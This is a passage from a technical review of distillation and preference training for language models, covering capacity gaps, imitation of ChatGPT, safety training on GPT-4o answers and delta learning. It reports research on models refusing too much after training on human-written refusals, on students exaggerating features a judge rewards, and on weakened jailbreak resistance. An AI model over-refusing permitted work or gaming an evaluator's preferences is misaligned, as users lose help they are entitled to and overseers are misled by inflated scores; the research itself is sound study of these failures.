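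Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, found that size matters only indirectly. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each by its cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own cross-entropy. Their law has the form

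student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation error

The imitation error shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, and grows as the teacher improves. In an invented example, the teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 while the imitation error rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The student's loss, which is the sum of the two, improves from 2.8 to 2.7. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.3 but the imitation error rises to 0.45, the student's loss goes back up to 2.75. The teacher is best for the student at the point where any further improvement would raise the imitation error by more than it lowers the teacher's loss.

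This makes the capacity gap a difference in learning ability, which covers both a model's size and how well it can be optimized. A linear rule for size follows as a special case when every teacher is trained on the amount of data that best uses its computing budget. The fitted law predicts losses to within about 1%, but those losses measure how well a student models web text and give little direct evidence of how well it reasons or answers users.

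### Small students and strong reasoners

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the capacity gap might largely disappear when students train on generated text, including in preference optimization, because they no longer have to match detailed probabilities. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the gap persisted under SFT. They trained ten students on chain-of-thought solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, which give the reasoning before the answer. One comparison was between teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. Another was between long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that checks and revises its reasoning, and shorter ones from a model of the same size. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved.

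| Student | Large minus small teacher | Long minus short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +6.5 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.3 | +3.8 |

The table shows differences, in points, in average score across five mathematics benchmarks. Two of them have only 30 and 40 questions, so a single question can move the average by more than half a point, and the smallest differences mean little. Still, the large teacher gave worse results only for students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and long reasoning gave worse results for every student up to 3 billion.

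A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspected that small students lack knowledge of the subject. In one example, a student trained on long solutions repeated its reasoning and never stopped.

They mixed the data to fix this, using one long solution for every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 45.9, compared with 40.3 on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 when using only one teacher. Mixing makes most of the examples easier and, unlike using a teacher assistant, adds no intermediate model.

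### The gap re-examined

Kajitsuka and colleagues reran these experiments with the published data and code, and added the students' scores from before distillation. In most configurations, the students had been better at mathematics before distillation, so the earlier comparison had mostly ranked teachers by how much their solutions harmed the students.

The mixing result also had a simpler explanation. The mixed runs used larger batches, so they made only a tenth as many updates to the model. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the large teacher's solutions alone in equally large batches, it did at least as well as with the mixture. They did not repeat this check on the 3-billion-parameter models that produced the scores above, but the benefit may have come mainly from making fewer updates to an already well-trained model.

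They then changed the test to match the choice a developer faces. They used the 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Every student was smaller than its teacher. Each teacher also contributed all of its correct solutions, whereas the earlier study had discarded any problem the other teacher failed. Averaging their published scores over the 15 tasks gives the following accuracies.

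| Student | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The gains from training are approximate, because the scores before training cover all the questions in each task and the scores after training cover only a held-out part. The gains are still far larger than the differences between teachers. On average, the capacity gap remains only for the smallest student, which scored 4.5 points higher with the 14B teacher, and long reasoning no longer does worse at any size.

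Results on individual tasks look less settled. Kajitsuka and colleagues counted a capacity gap when the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students and its lead shrank or reversed for larger ones. They found one on eight of the eleven tasks where distillation reliably helped when they compared teachers of different sizes, on two of ten when they compared short with long reasoning, and on one of five with teachers from Google's Gemma family. Their conclusion that the gap "does not consistently dominate" is fair, but eight of eleven is a substantial share. That count comes from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. They repeated four tasks with three random seeds, but none of those four was among the eight.

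The stronger teachers' advantage came mostly from solving more problems. On a task about closing brackets in the right order, the 72B teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the 14B teacher 49, and their students' accuracies differed by 18.5 points on average. When both taught from the same problems, the difference fell to 3.3 points. Over all 15 tasks, students taught from shared problems scored slightly higher with the 14B teacher (65.7) than with the 72B teacher (64.3), so the stronger model's solutions were no better for teaching when the problems were the same.

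Distillation still harmed the student where it was already competent. On a counting task just below the 30-point threshold, the 7B student's accuracy fell from 82% to between 40% and 56% after training on correct solutions from any of the four teachers. The cause is unknown, but possible explanations are forgetting, too many updates and a clash with the student's own style. Later experiments on data written by another model are relevant to the style explanation.

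Newer methods still treat the gap as a problem. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) notes that intermediate teachers are weaker than the original and may pass on errors, so it trains the strong teacher to write reasoning suited to the student. But aggressive fine-tuning can damage the teacher's reasoning.

### Imitating ChatGPT

A program can check answers to mathematics and logic puzzles. When people judge the answers instead, distillation can look more successful than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* is the clearest early statement of this worry. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but much of what training had changed was the form of the answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before imitation training, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second answer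 from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

On Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training the model on broad conversations with ChatGPT lowered its score to 15. Training the same model on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised its score to 27, closing most of the gap with ChatGPT. Some of this gain may come from format, since the test accepts only exact matches and these examples taught the model to answer in a few words.

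Later successes limit the 2023 result, but it still holds for its original case, which used a modest amount of general conversation to try to raise abilities that the conversation barely exercised. Busbridge and colleagues list the Gemma, Minitron and AFM model families as cases where distillation during pretraining beat ordinary training. Those models learned from soft labels over vast amounts of text, whereas the imitators saw at most 150 million tokens of conversation. The gains on BIG-Bench Hard challenge the result more directly, because they came from roughly a hundred written solutions per task. But those solutions were for the same tasks as the test, as in the successful narrow imitation.

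A large change in style also doesn't rule out other changes. Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose rank shifted most during distillation were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". These words are stylistic, but "wait" can also begin a check of the previous step, and the larger students got more problems right.

### From distillation to preference pairs

Some of these findings should apply to preference pairs too. A developer should compare the trained policy with the policy before training, not only with policies trained on other data. A very strong teacher is mainly a concern for very small students, since the average gap on BIG-Bench Hard disappeared once students reached 1.5 billion parameters. Better teachers may also help by being right more often. SFT on checked solutions can drop the problems a teacher fails, but a preference dataset usually has a chosen response for every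 prompt, so a weaker teacher's mistakes can end up as chosen responses.

Explanations based on soft labels do not apply to ordinary DPO, because it does not use the teacher's probabilities. They could apply when a teacher scores the student's own text token by token.

Distillation differs from DPO mainly in having no rejected response. Its loss stays high until the student gives the teacher's tokens a high probability, so a student that cannot imitate the teacher keeps receiving large updates. A policy can reach a low DPO loss even if it could never write the chosen response, which could spare it some of the damage that distillation does to small students.

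The same property makes superficial learning easier to miss. SFT penalizes the student on the token "84" in the answer about Mont Blanc until it can predict that token, however well it has copied the teacher's style. Under DPO, this penalty can shrink once the student's style has changed, as in the earlier example of clipped and chatty answers. This is most likely when one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, because style alone is then enough to tell them apart.

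## Safety training with GPT-4o's answers as the preferred side

Almost any chat model can refuse a harmful request, even if a small one can't match the wording of GPT-4o's refusals. It is also easy to count how often a trained model still complies with harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with several other sources of preferred answers for safety training, and GPT-4o's were among the worst.

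### Seven datasets from the same prompts

The experiment used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through the same SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Each then went through DPO with β = 0.1 for three passes over preference pairs built from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and only the source of the pairs varied.

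In three of the datasets, the student wrote every rejected answer. The chosen answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from PKU-SafeRLHF, where human annotators had preferred it to another answer. For two more datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. One pool held answers from the six students, and the other also included answers from GPT-4o and four larger open models. The remaining datasets were the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with their human labels, and pairs made of the best and worst of several student answers, as picked by a reward model.

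Each trained model then answered 100 plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a failure.

| Chosen over rejected | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over own | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Larger model over own | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Human-chosen over own | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
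| Pool of six students | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Pool with stronger models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Original human labels | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Own over own | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

With only 100 requests, a ten-point difference between two cells could be chance. But for all six students, the student's own answers gave the lowest failure rate, and the three datasets that paired an outside answer with one of the student's own gave the highest. Prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, produced a similar pattern. Repeating the own-answer method with fresh samples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate from 0.16 to 0.09 and then to 0.05.

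On general tasks the source of the pairs seemed to make little difference. In separate runs on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 on five benchmarks whichever dataset it trained on. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to safety. The benchmarks give limited support for that conclusion, because they test knowledge and common sense, their scores hardly changed with any of the data, and they might miss a similar failure in open-ended answers. The averages also obscure a difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All six student models scored 4 to 11 points higher on it with GPT-4o's answers than with their own.

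### A failure to improve

Llama-3.1-8B had a failure rate of 0.56 after SFT, and DPO on GPT-4o's answers left it unchanged. The "dramatically poorer safety outcomes" that Wang and colleagues describe are therefore poorer relative to other datasets, and this student did not improve on its starting rate. Human-chosen answers may have done some harm, since the rate rose to 0.64, but an increase of eight requests in a hundred could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B is the only student with a published starting rate.

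A cruder measure, the share of answers containing no standard refusal phrase, did fall with GPT-4o's answers, from 0.82 to 0.74. We would expect this if the model were learning the wording of refusals without becoming safer, but the change is again small.

Other training settings did not help. The team tried ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9, each at two learning rates, and the failure rate stayed between 0.53 and 0.57.

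### Signs of a shortcut

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen side, but declined slowly when the chosen answers were the model's own. The team also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it gave nearly every chosen answer a score close to 1 and nearly every rejected answer a score close to 0, whereas the scores overlapped when the chosen answers were the model's own.

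Wang and colleagues infer that the student learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. This fits the earlier example of clipped and chatty answers, in which a feature that changes quickly uses up the margin before a slower one has changed much. If that happened here, a smaller β should have helped, but the failure rate was still 0.54 or 0.55 at β = 0.01, a tenth of the value in the main runs. Perhaps three passes over the data were too few for the slower feature to catch up.

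The team's results with a different loss, IPO, are evidence against its view that the failed search over settings proves the data is at fault. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed target, so it also penalizes too wide a gap.

| Llama-3.1-8B, failure rate | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over own | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Larger model over own | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Human-chosen over own | 0.64 | 0.47 |
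| Original human labels | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Own over own | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Under IPO, the larger models' answers beat the original human labels, and GPT-4o's answers cut failures by two thirds. The pairs must therefore have contained usable information about safety that the model did not learn under DPO. The model's own answers were the best source under both losses, but the IPO results contradict the claim that stronger models' answers cannot teach safety.

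The team also tried to find the feature behind the shortcut by removing candidate features from the human-chosen pairs. Training on the original pairs had given a failure rate of 0.51. The student's own answers were longer, so the team matched the average lengths of the two sides, which gave 0.49. Stripping out stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols gave 0.60. Keeping only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53.

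None of these controls removes the cue to authorship, because a model's style shows in many features at once. *Style over Substance* (2026) indicates how strong this cue can be in a preference dataset of written descriptions of emotions. A classifier based on word frequencies identified which of seven systems had written each description, with 99.5% accuracy. A probe given only the lengths of two descriptions and the names of the systems that wrote them predicted the preferred one almost as well as a fine-tuned judge model (65.8 against 66.5 out of 100). The probe still scored 64.4 on pairs of similar length.

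### Strength, authorship and unchecked labels

GPT-4o pairs differ from own pairs in three ways. A stronger model wrote the chosen answer, an answer's label can always be predicted from which model wrote it, and nobody compared the two answers to see which was safer. The other datasets share some of these properties, so they help show which ones matter. The failure rates below are means over all six students.

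| Chosen over rejected | Stronger model wrote the chosen answer | Author gives away the label | Judge compared the two answers | Mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over own | yes | always | no | 0.54 |
| Larger model over own | yes | always | no | 0.55 |
| Human-chosen over own | sometimes | always | no | 0.57 |
| Pool of six students | rarely | partly | yes | 0.28 |
| Pool with stronger models | probably often | partly | yes | 0.22 |
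| Original human labels | sometimes | barely | yes | 0.26 |
| Own over own | no | no | yes | 0.14 |

The strength of the model that wrote the preferred answers is a poor predictor of how well safety training works. Adding GPT-4o and four larger models to the pool lowered the mean failure rate from 0.28 to 0.22. The human-chosen answers did as badly as GPT-4o's, although they came from relatives of Alpaca, an early open chat model, and some of those models were no larger than the students. The students had also trained on 50,000 examples from the same dataset during SFT, so they could probably have produced such answers easily.

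Two of the datasets use the same human-chosen answers. The mean failure rate was 0.26 when these answers were paired with ones that annotators had rejected, and 0.57 when they were paired with the student's own answers. The quality of the chosen answers and their distance from the policy were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

Replacing the rejected answers with the student's own made authorship a perfect predictor of which answer was preferred. It also meant that the preferred answer was no longer reliably the safer one. An annotator who sees two harmful answers may prefer the milder one. If the student refused that prompt, the new pair trains it to prefer mild compliance to refusal.

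Unchecked labels are a weaker explanation for the results with the GPT-4o pairs. GPT-4o presumably refuses most seriously harmful requests, while Llama-3.1-8B complied with more than half of those in the test. Many pairs should therefore have contained a safe answer and a harmful one, which makes the authorship cue the more likely cause. Other pairs would have contained two refusals and taught the model nothing about whether to refuse.

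Wang and colleagues describe variants in which a reward model picks the better of GPT-4o's answer and the student's, but they report no results for them. Those variants would have changed the labels and the authorship cue together. Keeping only the pairs in which GPT-4o's answer is clearly safer would be more informative, because it corrects the labels and leaves the cue in place. Having GPT-4o write both answers would remove the cue and leave the labels uncorrected, if nobody checked them.

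Two of the team's results suggest that a teacher's strength matters. With GPT-4o's answers, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 failed on 23% of requests, against 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed on 26%, against 66% at 7 billion. A narrower gap between student and teacher may have helped, although the larger students may also have been safer from the start. But Qwen2.5-14B failed on 55% of requests with answers from larger open models, which would be unexpected if distance from the teacher were the main problem.

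The other result is on toxicity, measured with ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. GPT-4o scored Llama-3.1-8B's outputs from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more toxic text. The score was 2.17 after training on GPT-4o's answers, 2.13 after training on larger models' answers, 1.87 with human-chosen answers and 1.74 with the model's own. Adding stronger models to the pool raised the score from 1.85 to 2.00. Here the worse scores do come from training on stronger models' answers, but the differences are small for a five-point scale.

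### Separability as a diagnostic

If easily separated pairs lead to shallow learning, developers could screen a preference dataset with a low-compute classifier before training on it. Wang and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against the failure rate for every student and dataset. The failure rate was highest where the two sides were easiest to separate and lowest where separability was moderate. It rose somewhat where the sides were hard to tell apart, perhaps because the labels there carried little information. But the most separable datasets were also the ones with unchecked labels, so the plot cannot show that separability itself caused the failures.

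A good safety dataset should be fairly separable, because refusals and compliant answers tend to differ from their first words. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) uses this difference by cutting both answers in each pair to the length of the shorter one, which gives their openings more weight. After DPO on full answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer answer always chosen, Llama-3 8B gave safe answers on AdvBench 78.3% of the time and Mistral 7B only 45.2%. Training on the shortened answers raised these figures to 87.3% and 82.1%. Correct labels were thus not enough for Mistral, and shortening the answers made up most of the shortfall. A different judge model scored these answers, so the percentages are only loosely comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

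Chosen and rejected answers are partly separable in ordinary preference data too. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that models' internal activations for the two groups mostly overlapped, but the groups' centers were clearly apart. Shuffling the labels removed this difference, which the paper takes as evidence of genuine preference structure. Shuffling would also remove a difference due to authorship, so the test doesn't show which of the two caused the separation. The separation was weaker in HH-RLHF, which the paper attributes to noisier annotation. A missing authorship cue would explain this equally well, because a single model wrote most of the answers in HH-RLHF.

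A large difference between teacher and student can be useful when both are the same model. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the student as teacher and gives it extra safety instructions. The instructions that most often changed the copy's behavior also produced the safest students. A developer therefore needs to know what the classifier has learned. One way to find out is to run it on harmless prompts, where neither answer is safer. If it still separates the two models' answers, it has learned to recognize which model wrote them.

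### Later attempts to teach refusal

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video company Bilibili compared refusals written by people with refusals written by the model being trained, so neither set came from a stronger model. They used DPO to train a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model to prefer the refusals to its usual answers. The model wrote its own refusals after a system prompt told it to refuse. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, which means the model gave their tokens a low average probability. Training on them made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities. Training on the self-written refusals avoided both problems.

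The human-written example that Li and colleagues print is a stock apology, which a model of any size could learn to write. Only its wording was something the model would not have produced itself, and that was apparently enough to cause trouble. But the apology would also fit any request, while the model's own refusal addresses the question about computer viruses. A policy that learns to produce the apology could easily learn to refuse everything. Li and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

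*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect fewer side effects from training on a model's own refusals. Suppose the model answers a prompt safely with probability p. Keeping only its safe answers and rescaling their probabilities gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is −log p, or 0.82 for p = 0.44. Every other distribution over safe answers, including a teacher's, has a larger divergence. In the paper's experiments, SFT made reasoning models substantially safer while their reasoning stayed competitive. The argument explains why a model's own answers should disturb it less, but not why GPT-4o's answers failed to make Llama-3.1-8B safer.

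DPO can also fail when the preferred answers come from the model itself. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. One attempt used pairs of the model's own answers, with a refusal preferred over a harmful answer. By the end of training the model ranked almost every pair correctly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Training metrics can therefore be good without any change in behavior, even when the model wrote both answers. The parallel with the GPT-4o pairs is imperfect, because the average margin reached only 1.03 (a loss of about 0.31) and training may have stopped too soon. SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, did work, raising the next version's refusal rate on harmful requests from 1–3% to 97.2%.

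How often the model already refuses may explain some of these differences. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the models that DPO made less safe already refused most unsafe prompts, so most preference pairs built from their own answers contained two refusals. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 56% of requests after SFT, so it could supply both safe and harmful answers for a judge to tell apart.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of models, describes a way to filter out uninformative pairs. The model writes four answers to each safety prompt, and a judge scores them for safety from 1 to 5. A pair enters the dataset only if the best answer scores above 3 and beats the worst by at least one point. If a model refused 44% of the time on every prompt, four samples would include both a refusal and a compliant answer for about 86% of prompts. At a refusal rate of 2%, they would do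 so for only 8%, so most prompts would yield no useful pair. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also recommends sampling safety pairs from the current policy, arguing that unnatural refusals teach shortcuts. A model that almost never refuses would first need another way to produce refusals, such as the system prompt that Bilibili used.

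## Pairing stronger with weaker models: delta learning and Olmo 3

In the safety experiments, the strength of the model that wrote the preferred answers predicted the result poorly. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on preferred answers no better than what the models could already write. They hypothesize that in preference training, models learn from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, which they call the delta. If so, training on a pair can make a model better than the pair's chosen answer, even when SFT on that answer would make the model worse.

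The idea came from a pilot with UltraFeedback, the older public dataset. The team removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a public ranking of chatbots, so the strongest model left in the data was the older Vicuna-33B. SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same preference pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

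### Three bold sections over two

A toy experiment isolates the effect by using the number of bold section headings as the quality to improve. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the training responses itself, with instructions specifying how many bold sections to include. The team then trained the same model on these responses and counted the bold sections in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections per answer afterwards |
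|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

A model that already wrote about six bold sections learned to write 81 after training on pairs that preferred three sections to two. The pairs favored more sections but set no limit. In Geng and colleagues' example, the trained model puts nearly every word in bold, which nobody would want. The number of bold sections is also a surface feature, so the toy result shows only that DPO can push such a feature far beyond its level in either response of a pair.

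To test general quality, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 62.7 with SFT on its own answers and to 63.2 with DPO on reversed labels. The hypothesis predicts this order, but a gain of 0.4 points is very small.

### An 8B student and a 3B teacher

The main experiment started from the *Tulu 3* 8B SFT model and used the prompts from the *Tulu 3* preference data. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. No judge compared the two answers. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers from Qwen2.5-3B 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the *Tulu 3* data.

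| Pairs | Average: chosen model | Average: student after | GSM8K: chosen model | GSM8K: student after | MATH: chosen model | MATH: student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
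| *Tulu 3* data | various | 63.0 | various | 84.2 | various | 42.6 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. The best small-model pairs matched the *Tulu 3* data, although generating their chosen answers took about 6% of the computation. The original labels had also cost roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o fees. The 0.4-point difference is best read as a tie, especially since the team reports the best of five random seeds for its own model. The *Tulu 3* team also selected its model from several seeds.

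The "weak" Qwen2.5-3B matches the student on average but scores twice as high on MATH, so the student's improvement on MATH could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. GSM8K gives clearer evidence. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores ten points below the student there, and the student still gained four points from preferring that model's answers.

The improvement is also uneven. AlpacaEval, MATH and TruthfulQA account for more than two thirds of the total gain from the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges the answers, the student went from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice the chosen model's 17.8. The student may have scored so far above the chosen model by exaggerating features the judge rewards, much as the toy model exaggerated bold text. But scores also rose on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers, so style cannot explain all of the gains.

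Some of the pairs clearly differ in substance. One prompt is a word problem about how many of 30 cupcakes are left after everyone in a class gets one. The 3B model's answer counts the teacher and the teacher's aide and gets the correct answer, 4, while the 1.5B model's answer leaves them out and gets 6. In other pairs, the chosen answer is more detailed, or includes an explanation where the rejected one is only "Yes". The chosen answers were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), so the student could not have succeeded just by learning to write more.

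In all these pairs, which model wrote a response determines whether it is preferred, as in the datasets that failed in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments. But here both models belong to one family and presumably share much of their style, so quality would account for more of the difference between their responses. The loss also differed, because Geng and colleagues divided log-probabilities by length and used β = 5 or 10. For a 700-token answer, β = 5 is equivalent to about 0.007 in ordinary DPO, which is lower than any value Wang and colleagues tried. With a lower β, a pair continues to affect training for longer. No one has tested these two explanations for the different results separately.

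*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) restates this worry as a requirement on the data. It divides features into those the policy should learn to prefer, such as correctness, and spurious ones, such as formatting and length. In an ideal dataset, choosing the answer with more of any given spurious feature would match the preference label half the time, no better than chance. Pairing answers from two fixed models does not ensure this.

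The method also weakened the student's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The student resisted 90.1% of them before DPO, 74.7% after DPO on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and 79.1% after DPO on the *Tulu 3* data. Its refusals of plainly unsafe requests barely changed. Geng and colleagues suggest that the delta favored weaker resistance, because Qwen2.5-3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than the 1B model, yet the student trained on that pair still fell to 82.0%. Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts, which all the datasets shared.

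### What survives a change of task

The main result held under several changes. The student averaged 62.9 when GPT-4o labeled the preferred responses, instead of the larger model's response always being preferred. The two labeling methods agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Training with SimPO, a preference loss that doesn't use a reference model, gave an average of 62.4. For a different student, OLMo-2-7B, training on pairs that preferred the 3B model's response to the 1.5B model's raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as training on its own original preference data.

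*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that pairing a stronger model with a weaker one also works for long reasoning, even though a weak model's errors accumulate over many steps. It compared pairs from a 7B and a 3B reasoning model with pairs in which the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer. DPO improved the student by similar amounts with either set of pairs, although SFT on the 7B model's answers made the student worse and SFT on DeepSeek-R1's made it better.

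*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that pairs from a 7B and a 3B model trained for web search did not improve a stronger student. The paper also checked how often the size rule gives a correct label. Across seven sources of pairs, only 18% to 24% of the pairs had one correct and one wrong answer when compared with the reference, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Where only one answer was correct, it came from the larger model in 85% to 89% of the search pairs but only about 66% of the reasoning pairs, so about a third of those reasoning labels trained the student to prefer the wrong answer.

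### Twenty-one pairings of Qwen models

The most informative experiment on reach varied the strength of both the model that wrote the preferred answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues took the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always preferring the larger model's answers. They trained a copy of the same 8B student on each dataset, which used 100,000 prompts. To measure the difference in quality within each pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from every model on a scale of 1 to 5.

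The student's gain grew with this difference up to about 0.55 points and then leveled off. The *Tulu 3* data fell on the same curve, although a judge had built its pairs from a large pool of models. When a 1.5B model wrote the chosen answers, the student gained less than the delta predicted. Geng and colleagues put this down to the chosen model being much weaker than the student, so the chosen answers do need some minimum quality.

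Once the chosen answers reached the student's own level, making them better added little. The team compared the best pairing for each chosen model, and the gains were about the same from 3B answers upwards, even though this comparison slightly favors the large models, since the 72B answers had six possible partners and the 3B answers only two. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and its gains kept growing with the teacher's strength. Even SFT on 72B answers helped less than DPO on 3B answers, but the student had already been through SFT on answers from GPT-4o and people, which may have left further SFT little to add.

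The flat curve suggests that the student learned little more from the 72B answers than it would have from the 3B answers. This conflicts with the claim, examined in the next section, that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling. The curve may be flat partly because every run made a single pass over the data at a low learning rate, which might be too little training for the student to benefit from the better answers.

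Two of the 21 datasets, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. In both runs, the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely. They leave open which properties of a delta, apart from its size, make it useful.

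The conjecture fits part of the evidence. The same 72B answers improved the student when the rejected answers came from a 7B or smaller model, so the chosen answers cannot have caused the damage by themselves. Noisy labels are another possible explanation, because a 72B answer is often no better than a 32B one, though noise alone should leave the student roughly where it was, as happened when the chosen and rejected answers both had three bold sections. The conjecture does not easily explain why preferring 32B answers to 14B answers, both from strong models, did not push the student below its starting point. A direct test would repeat the failed runs with an added SFT term, which keeps the chosen answers probable. If the student still got worse, displacement would not be the cause.

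### The geometry of two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is 0 or 1 depending on which side of a flat boundary through the origin it lies. An arrow perpendicular to the boundary describes it, so each model can be represented by an arrow too. A model's error rate is the angle between its arrow and the true one, divided by 180°. A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° off, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° off.

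For each input, the better teacher's label is chosen and the worse teacher's is rejected. The loss is

L = −[log p(chosen label) − log p(rejected label)]

If the teachers agree on an input, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change. If they disagree, the student moves toward the better teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, the student's arrow moves in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length one. The component of this difference toward the truth is the better teacher's cosine minus the worse one's, cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.28, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student.

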